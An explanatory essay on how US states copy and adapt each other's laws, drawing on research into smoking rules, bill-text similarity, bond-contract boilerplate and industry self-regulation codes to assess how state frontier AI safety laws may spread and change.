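Some of the most direct evidence that states copy each other's laws comes from health insurance. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied how states changed the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children in poorer families, between 1998 and 2001. Each observation was a pair of states in a given year, such as Ohio and Indiana in 1999. Using pairs lets a researcher examine which features of the second state led the first to follow it.

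States copied successful policies more often than failing ones. They also tended to follow states that resembled them in politics, population and budget, not just their neighbours. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that lowered the program's costs, and it influenced legislatures more than administrative agencies. Legislators may therefore notice that another state's policy saves money sooner than they notice that it protects people. If so, safety laws may be slower to spread, because they seldom save a state money in the short run.

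A policy can also succeed politically whether or not it benefits the public. Karch (2024) points out in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* that lawmakers may copy a policy because they expect it to help them win re-election. An AI safety law could help them do that years before anyone knows whether it prevents harm.

Shipan and Volden looked at whether a city had the opportunity to learn from others, because they had no direct measure of whether city smoking rules succeeded. Their data covered all 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people in 2000, and three kinds of rule, on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes. For every year from 1975 to 2000, they checked whether each city that still lacked a given rule adopted it. In an average year, about 1.5% of those cities did.

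| Mechanism | What the researchers measured | Change in the odds of adoption, when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under such a rule | 49% higher for every 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for an increase of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had the rule | Three times as high |
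| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | Whether the state barred local rules | 94% lower |

For a city with a 1.5% chance of adopting a rule in a given year, tripling the odds raises the chance to about 4.4%. The imitation figure is also too high, because a city can learn from a larger neighbour's rule as well as copy it. When Shipan and Volden tested all the mechanisms together, their estimate for imitation fell by more than half.

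The effect of imitation also faded fastest. Two years after the larger neighbour acted, it was an estimated half as strong or thereabouts, while the effects of learning and competition had each fallen by less than a quarter. This fits the theory, because a city that merely wants to resemble its neighbour acts quickly or loses interest, whereas evidence about a rule stays useful and restaurant owners continue to fear losing customers to the next town.

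Larger cities learned more from rules elsewhere in their state and were less influenced by larger neighbours. Each extra percentage point of the state's population covered by a rule raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 people and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. A larger neighbour's example raised the odds by 59% in a city of 50,000 but only 34% in a city of 500,000, and it had no effect once a city reached about 1.2 million people. Shipan and Volden attribute these differences to big cities having larger and more professional governments.

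The study's weak point is that it measures learning by how many people live under a rule, without checking whether the rule worked. If opinion turned against smoking across a whole state, many of its cities might have acted without learning anything from each other. The researchers controlled for smoking rates, income, education and the year, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They defend the measure by arguing that smoking rules turned out well, since governments rarely repealed them and health studies later found benefits. They concede that it is harder to say what one city learned from another when evidence of success is limited. Evidence that frontier AI laws work is also limited, so the same difficulty applies to them.

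### When a higher government steps in

The 94% drop is unsurprising, because a local rule has little use if the state has already overridden it. But Shipan and Volden cite a study of North Carolina, where local rulemaking rose sharply just before a state ban on new local smoking rules took effect. The state gave localities three months to adopt rules that would survive the ban, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

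The threat of a higher-level law that limits how strict their rules can be can lead governments to pass new rules quickly, as long as they expect those rules to survive. The FRONTIER Act would give states less reason to hurry, because it would override the frontier AI laws they already have.

Lower governments can also influence higher ones. *Bottom-Up Federalism*, an earlier study by Shipan and Volden, tested whether city smoking laws made a state law more likely, by building momentum, or less likely, by relieving the pressure for one. It found that policies spread from cities to states, and that states with more professional governments were better at learning from their cities.

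By analogy, state AI laws might make a federal law more likely. The analogy doesn't show how strong the federal law would be, and the tobacco industry turned to state governments to win fights it was losing in the cities.

### Who copies word for word

To find out who copies most, Hansen and colleagues compared the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. They scored each pair of bills with cosine similarity, a standard tool for detecting plagiarism:

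similarity = Σ(Aᵢ × Bᵢ) / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the numbers of times that word i appears in the first and second bill. Suppose one tiny bill contains only "developer" three times, "report" twice and "audit" once, and another is the same but without "audit". The top of the fraction is 9 + 4 = 13, and the bottom is √14 × √13, or about 13.5. The similarity is therefore about 0.96, or 96 on the 100-point scale that the researchers used, even though the second bill leaves out the audit.

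The method also ignores word order, and the team deleted all numbers before comparing the texts. California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill. If a legislature made the same cut in a bill it copied, the score would not change. Cosine similarity is therefore a fair measure of how much drafting a legislature did, but it does not reliably show whether the result was weaker. ACLU (2026) warns that copied AI bills often contain small changes that are sometimes significant.

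Linder and colleagues used an alignment technique that preserves word order. In their work on school guidance, Memon and colleagues counted exact phrases of five, eight and ten words shared by two documents. They separately counted sentences with nearly the same meaning, which can reveal paraphrasing. Neither count shows which document came first.

Hansen and colleagues scored each new law against the most similar earlier law from any state. The average score was 63. Texas's 1999 "safe haven" law, which lets a parent give up a newborn safely, and Indiana's 2000 law score 71. Indiana clearly took sentences from Texas but changed the age limit and added a clause to protect the identity of whoever leaves the child. A score in this range can therefore reflect both copying and real changes.

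Legislatures with fewer resources copied more. One index of resources combines staff, session length and members' pay. The predicted similarity score falls by about 21 points between New Hampshire, at the bottom of that index, and California, at the top. With a second index, the drop is 14 points. Money for staff looked like the most probable cause, but that result was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that made fewer assumptions about the data.

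Interest groups mattered too. Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist whose work on business-backed model bills is cited by Hansen and colleagues, had already drawn attention to states that paste in text from earlier bills. Six of the 12 policies had a model bill behind them. States were more likely to adopt those six, and the resulting laws scored about nine points higher for similarity. Groups may prefer to write model bills on subjects that are easy to copy, so the model bills may not account for the whole nine points. Legislatures with more resources rewrote more of the text whether or not a model bill existed, which suggests that staff can partly offset a lobbyist's draft.

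In their LSE article, Jansa and a co-author are more worried about model bills. They argue that if unelected groups supply the language of many state laws, states may not be experimenting with policy at all.

Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, examined 18 policies and found that legislatures rewrite complex ones more than simple ones. Legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies at about the same rate as those with many. Frontier AI laws are complex, so these findings suggest that even legislatures with few resources will adapt them.

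Party politics also affects which states follow each other. Hansen and colleagues found that a state was less likely to adopt a policy if its government was ideologically distant from the first adopter's. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) connects such patterns to growing coordination among activists, interest groups and each party's policymakers, citing *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2022) and other work. The three states with frontier AI laws all have Democratic governors. Nobody yet knows whether a Republican state would accept the same text or would want a template from another Republican state.

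### Are later versions stronger?

Political scientists call it reinvention when a state changes a policy as it adopts it. In the classic view, which Hansen and colleagues attribute to Glick and Hays (1991) and Mooney and Lee (1995), each adopter learns from the last and adds to the policy, making it more comprehensive. Glick and Hays studied living wills, which set out the medical treatment people would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Mooney and Lee studied abortion law reform before *Roe v. Wade*. Clark (1985) had suggested the opposite, that late adopters are more cautious.

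Hays (1996) gives a reason why both could be right. He studied child abuse protections, compensation for crime victims and public funding of campaigns, and found that the states with the greatest social need for a policy tended to adopt less comprehensive versions than the first states to adopt it. If that pattern held for AI, the states most exposed to harm from a technology might pass the less comprehensive laws.

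Most of these studies divided a policy into provisions and counted how many each state included. This comes closer to measuring a law's strength than comparing vocabulary does, but an exemption adds to the count even though it weakens the law. A count also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a ban on dangerous releases. New York's amended RAISE Act has a rule-making office that SB 53 lacks, and SB 53 has whistleblower protections that the RAISE Act lacks, so these differences cancel out in a simple count.

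Hansen and colleagues found that later adopters' texts were more similar to earlier ones, and they read this as states settling on common terms after a period of experiment. Part of that result may come from the method, which kept only each law's highest similarity score against any earlier law. The second state to adopt a policy has one earlier law to be compared with and the twentieth has 19, so the highest score would tend to rise even if states copied no more than before.

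A close copy can still differ in an important way. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law has a very high similarity score of 88 against Florida's 2005 law. But Oklahoma's version also protects people who use deadly force in self-defence at work, a short addition that greatly widens the law. Whether this made the law stronger depends on whether it is judged by the protection it gives the shooter or the person shot.

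Combining provisions from several states carries its own risk, because a clause that worked in its original law may not work alongside different clauses. Indiana's 2015 law on religious freedom included one provision that defined corporations as people and another that let people invoke religious freedom in disputes not involving the government. South Carolina had already passed a provision similar to the first, and Texas had passed one similar to the second. Together, Indiana's two provisions allowed businesses to discriminate legally against gay and transgender people, and legislators soon had to amend the law. Illinois likewise assembled its frontier law from pieces of other states' laws and bills, and its audit did not work once the ban on risky releases was no longer in the same section.

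There is less evidence on whether the first adopter goes back to improve its own law. Hansen and colleagues suggest that well-resourced legislatures may be able to risk copying a law now because they can monitor and revise it later, but they did not test this. They also cite a 2016 study by Carley and colleagues, which tracked both the adoption and amendment of state renewable energy targets. It concluded that a state's party politics, administrative institutions and economic conditions affect how it changes a borrowed policy. If so, a first adopter might not update its law just because another state had found something better.

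Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study repeal in the same way. Colorado would make a good case, because it abandoned its AI act before the act took effect, while legislators elsewhere were still introducing bills that used similar terms.

### What copying cost organ donation

Most studies of copied laws examine only their adoption or wording. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports an exception, in which Jansa compared how much states copied with how many organ donors they registered, using data from the interest group Donate Life America. More copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success. If that means 12% fewer registrations, a state that would have gained 100,000 new donors under a law written for local conditions would gain about 88,000 under a copied one.

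Jansa points out that each lost registration could mean someone goes without a transplant. But the estimate may overstate the harm from copying, because legislatures with few resources copy more, and their states may also spend less on running and advertising a donor registry. That would lower registrations no matter how original the law was.

An average loss of 12% is tolerable for a policy whose benefits add up person by person, if the only alternative is no law. The same figure is less reassuring for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, because one gap in the copied text could outweigh the benefits of the rest.

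### What the new research on AI bills has found

Research on AI legislation has so far found less borrowing between states than the best-known cases suggest. In the August 2025 doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim compared the texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was between bills from the same state, where legislators reintroduced a failed bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same one. California's performers' bill, for example, was first introduced as AB 459 and later reintroduced as AB 2602. Across states, Kim found converging rhetoric but only limited reuse of text from one session to the next.

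A conference summary from April 2026, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, describes copying between states as rare and mostly limited to definitions. It covers the same years and a similar number of bills, so it probably reports on the same data and is not a second confirmation.

These findings are compatible with heavy borrowing in the frontier laws. A few closely related bills would have little effect on results from a set of 600, and Kim's data end too early to include New York's rewrite or the Illinois act. Definitions can also matter a great deal. The phrase "the controlling factor" in Workday's model bill and the 10^26 threshold are both parts of definitions that determine who has to obey the rest of the law.

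There is also less AI regulation to copy than the number of AI bills suggests. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI. They sorted these with a language model, and people checked the results. Regulatory bills made up 61.7% of the total, but one in four was purely procedural, creating a task force or ordering a study or report. Two procedural bills may match closely even though neither state has committed to a policy.

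*Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks at the frontier bills more closely. It reports that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, reproduces California's text, whereas most of the other states' bills add something. Two Illinois bills, for example, would have changed the state's freedom of information law. This mildly supports the floor hypothesis, but only at introduction, when legislators can add a duty very easily. New York's RAISE Act originally required an outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the act.

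Kim's results on which bills pass help explain why so many additions disappear. Bills were more likely to become law if they had more co-sponsors and if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. A governor's preference for an existing template may therefore matter more than the sponsor's first draft.

### Learning from harms that have not happened

Nearly every diffusion study before the recent work on AI bills followed a policy that had already spread widely, a bias that Hansen and colleagues acknowledge in their field. Policies that one state tried and no other state copied rarely appear in the data, so researchers know little about good laws that didn't spread. The AI studies reduce this bias by including bills that failed, but they have no results to measure yet.

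Waiting to see whether a law works may not help much when the law is meant to prevent catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year without a law and a 1% chance with an effective one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% if the law works and 82% if it does nothing. An official who initially gave the law a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 53% after ten years without a disaster. City councils deciding on smoking rules had much better evidence, because people smoke and fall ill every year.

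Comparing states would not solve the problem either. Researchers can study a restaurant rule in one city by comparing its restaurants with those in the next city, which the rule doesn't affect. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois bind largely the same developers, whose models people use in all 50 states. If the laws make those models safer, Texas benefits too, and comparing it with California would show no difference.

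Legislators could learn more from smaller failures, such as a safeguard that didn't work or a test that a developer promised but never ran. The published summaries of the Illinois audits should reveal some of these failures, though the first audits are not due until 2028. The incident reports will reveal fewer, because all three states mostly define an incident as harm that has already occurred.

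## What studies of contract boilerplate and industry codes have found

Nearly all governments kept using one standard sentence in their bond contracts for years after courts read it in a way that most of the bond market thought wrong. Their lawyers could have left it out of any new bond, because each bond has its own contract. Research on such boilerplate helps explain why rules survive after people have seen their faults. Separate research on voluntary industry codes covers how companies behave under rules they wrote themselves.

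### Why an inferior clause stays in use

*Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) argues that a clause many firms use has two advantages over a custom one. The first is learning benefits from past use, because earlier drafters have found the mistakes, courts have ruled on the meaning, and investors know how the clause affects a bond's price. The second is network benefits from future use. If many firms will have the same clause in the coming years, courts will go on interpreting it and lawyers will stay familiar with it.

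Neither advantage depends on the clause being a good one. As an invented example, suppose ten firms use an old clause whose content is worth 50 to each, and the content of a better clause would be worth 60. Either clause is worth another 3 to a firm for every other firm that uses it, because shared use reduces uncertainty about how courts and investors will treat it.

| Other firms that have already switched | Value of keeping the old clause | Value of switching |
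|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 60 |
| 2 | 71 | 66 |
| 3 | 68 | 69 |
| 9 | 50 | 87 |

The first firm to switch would lose 17, so no firm goes first, even though all ten would gain 10 by switching together. Three firms would have to switch at a loss before a fourth would gain by switching.

Kahan and Klausner describe three ways this can leave firms with a poor standard. A clause may have been good once but become obsolete, as the compute threshold in the frontier AI laws might. It may have been poor from the start. Or it may suit most firms but not the minority that copies it anyway.

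Lawyers have their own reasons to keep a standard clause. Clients find it hard to judge a contract until something goes wrong. The client then blames the lawyer if a custom clause failed, but is less likely to if the clause was standard, because many other lawyers made the same mistake. A lawyer may therefore choose the standard clause even when a custom one would probably serve the client better.

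Habit may also lead drafters to keep standard wording. Kahan and Klausner cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable power and others with less reliable power at rates 30% lower. About 60% of each group chose to keep the service they had, and only about 6% wanted the other group's. The idea that contract drafters treat standard wording the same way is a conjecture, and Kahan and Klausner do not estimate how much any of these causes matters.

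Some boilerplate improves over time. *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, followed business and consumer contracts over seven years and found that sellers were more likely to revise terms they could learn about from experience. A shop soon learns what its refund policy costs, but a clause about a government's default may go untested for decades, and so may a legal duty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

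### A sentence few lawyers could explain

"Pari passu" is Latin for "on an equal footing". For more than a century, government bonds have included a clause promising that the bond ranks pari passu with the government's other debts. The clause did not make clear what equal rank requires when a government cannot pay everyone. On a narrow reading, the government only promises not to pass a law that demotes the bond. On a broad reading, if it pays some bondholders, it must also pay the others in proportion.

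Suppose a government in financial trouble owes two lenders 100 each. The first agrees to accept 30, and the second holds out for the full amount. On the narrow reading, the government can pay the first lender 30 and leave the second to sue. On the broad reading, it cannot pay the first lender the full 30 unless it also pays the second 100, so agreeing to accept less looks foolish.

A Brussels court accepted something like the broad reading in a case against Peru around 2000. In December 2011 a federal court in New York ruled that Argentina had to pay its holdouts proportionally, and an appeals court affirmed the ruling the next year.

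Gulati and Scott, in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, drew on more than 200 interviews to find out why the clause had survived the Brussels ruling. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, most of the practitioners who drafted these contracts could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. The book's opening chapter quotes a lawyer whose firm had a computer program that let junior staff produce a contract in three and a half minutes. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati report in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* that lawyers often explain such terms with stories about their origins.

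The clause may once have had a clear purpose. *Pari Passu Lost and Found*, a history of sovereign bankruptcy from 1798 to 1873, argues that drafters wrote such clauses to gain an advantage in disputes before the London stock exchange. This is compatible with the interviews, since later lawyers could have kept copying the words after forgetting their purpose.

Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, tested whether governments had chosen the wording of their bonds deliberately. They examined 691 bond offerings by 90 governments from June 2011 to December 2016. If they had, governments with Argentina's version should have amended it to restore the bargain they wanted, and the others should have left theirs alone. If the differences were accidental, all the governments should have moved to a single version.

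| Wording | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally "in right of payment", as in Argentina's contract | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Equal rank, except where the government's own mandatory law overrides it | 47.2% | 21.5% |

Most moved to the oldest and simplest version. Twelve times, governments even gave up the exception for their own law, although it offered them the best protection against holdouts. That is hard to explain if they made the change on purpose.

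But they moved slowly. By the end of September 2014, nearly three years after the New York ruling, only three governments had changed the core wording. Others added a warning to investors or a note on how they understood the clause. Market participants gave the researchers four reasons for waiting:

- Investors might react badly to the first government that departed from the standard.
- A higher court might still correct the ruling.
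- New wording could cast doubt on the government's older bonds, which still had the old clause.
- The officials and bankers who issue a bond have usually moved on by the time the government defaults.

Copied texts can also contain errors that nobody notices until someone has a reason to exploit them. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes how a party can use such an error as leverage in a later dispute. Someone could use the misplaced "not" in New York's digital replica law in the same way.

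### How the wording finally changed

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body that publishes standard bond terms, began consulting its members on a model pari passu ("equal rank") clause in December 2013. It published the clause in August 2014 as *Standard Pari Passu Provision for the Terms and Conditions of Sovereign Notes*. The clause keeps the promise of equal rank but adds that the government has "no obligation to effect equal or rateable payment(s)" on its other foreign debts.

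In October 2014 the leading lawyers and government debt managers discussed the problem at three meetings, held at Columbia Law School, the annual gathering of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Governments then began changing the core wording much faster. Two of the researchers had organised the Columbia meeting to find out why the clause had not changed, and they concede that the meeting may have helped to change it. Argentina had also defaulted again that summer, so the meetings may not fully explain the faster change.

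An earlier reform of the same contracts went through similar stages. In *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution*, Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012) studied collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders accept new payment terms on behalf of everyone. From 1990 to 1994, no government introduced a new version in New York. Financial crises in Mexico and Asia then prompted four minor borrowers, Bosnia, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Egypt, to experiment. But 86% of the bonds issued between 1995 and 2001 still used an old model that required every bondholder to agree to a change in payment terms.

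Argentina's default in 2001 and pressure from public bodies ended that model's dominance. In 2002 the IMF proposed an international bankruptcy court for governments. Mexico and Brazil had been openly sceptical of collective action clauses, but now each introduced its own version, as did Turkey and Uruguay. Mexico's became the new standard and was used in 55% of the bonds issued from 2002 to 2011, while the old model's share fell to 17%. Mexico used the same 75% voting threshold that Kazakhstan had tried in 1997. Similarly, Illinois later enacted an audit clause that larger states had abandoned.

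In both reforms, a shock made people want a change, but the wording changed widely only when influential organisations backed a replacement and the biggest players expected others to adopt it. In the ten-firm example, this amounts to persuading four firms to switch on the same day, after which the other six gain by following. The two cases come from one market and involve many of the same lawyers, so they are limited evidence about other fields. The voting reform took about two and a half years, while the simpler pari passu fix took nearly 15 years from the Brussels ruling. Choi, Gulati and Scott suspect the voting reform was faster because people understood the clause's purpose, which made it easier to agree on a replacement.

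### The chemical industry's code

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and required its members to adopt it. The code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes", for example, but let each company set its own target. Companies also assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

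King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured whether members polluted less. They used official emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

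Members tended to be larger, better known and dirtier for their type of business than other firms, and they did not improve faster. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though few firms joined or left during the period, which made an effect harder to detect.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the code drew critics' attention to non-members. They also argue that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders cannot easily tell a diligent member from one that has only signed up. Their models explain little of the variation in how fast firms improved, and members may have looked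 dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which let researchers test whether outside audits would make the program more effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents.

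These results give little support to the idea that an audit alone makes a voluntary code effective. But an average effect close to zero can hide gains at some plants, and results depend heavily on what the auditor checks. If a code requires only management procedures, a plant can pass without cutting its pollution. The Illinois audit of AI developers has a similar limit.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still uses outside auditors. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo these audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. We can't credit the code with that fall without knowing how plants outside it did over the same period.

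Nuclear power is a more hopeful example. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who found that the American industry's own safety body had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The body dealt with few companies, which competed less than chemical firms do, and a government regulator backed it. Twice it gave the regulator its assessment of a member company, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

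### Codes that keep stricter laws away

Companies may adopt a code to make a law seem unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this on how an established company deters a rival from entering its market. In their model, the public takes the place of the rival and must spend resources to enter politics and demand regulation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign to win it would cost 40. The public would gain 60 by campaigning, so it campaigns. If companies first adopt a code worth 65, the law would add only 35, less than the cost of the campaign. The public then doesn't campaign and has 65 instead of 60. Companies gain too if the code costs them less than the law and the political fight would have.

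Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation of this kind leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. In the example, the public has to know what the code is worth. If people believe it is worth 65 but companies deliver only 20, the public gives up a net gain of 60 in exchange for 20. This is a real risk for AI. When researchers looked for public evidence that companies were keeping their White House pledges, the companies scored only 53% on average.

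The three economists used membership of conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was. When membership rose, companies released less toxic pollution. This fits the theory, although companies may also have been responding to the lawsuits and bad publicity that a growing environmental movement can bring. If the threat of regulation motivates restraint, a federal law that stopped states from regulating frontier AI without imposing strong duties of its own could weaken companies' reasons to keep their voluntary promises.

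*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on whether industry codes reduce demand for laws. Voters, activists and government officials all became less inclined to seek strict environmental rules when companies had modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

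Companies can also influence the law more directly. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms sometimes profit by lobbying for inefficient rules and then behaving better than those rules require. Whether society gains or loses overall depends on the cost of political influence.

### From bonds and chemicals to AI rules

The bond studies apply most directly to union contracts, though unions have more reason to get a flawed clause fixed. New bonds came out every few months, but the pari passu clause was not fixed because hardly anyone involved had a reason to raise it. The actors stood to lose from their contract's outdated definition of a replica, and they got it changed at the first renewal.

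Statutes usually come with no such renewal, but they are easier to correct in another way, because one vote changes the rule for every company in the state. Nobody has to wait for old contracts to expire, and no company has to go first. States face the first-mover problem instead, since the first to depart from the wording their frontier AI laws share gives up some uniformity. That loss may still be small because courts have had little time to interpret these laws, but it will grow as they issue more rulings on the present wording.

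The small number of frontier developers makes coordinated change easier. Changing bond contracts meant persuading dozens of governments and their lawyers, whereas six AI companies could agree in December 2026 to hire auditors by the end of the month. Having so few companies also makes it easier for them to weaken the rules. They can easily agree on an undemanding code, and a code that all of them have joined is the kind most likely to reduce demand for a law. The companies also know far more about their models than the officials who would regulate them.

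Like frontier AI, the nuclear industry had few companies, but the regulator that backed its industry code could close a plant. None of the three state frontier AI laws gives officials a comparable power over an AI model.
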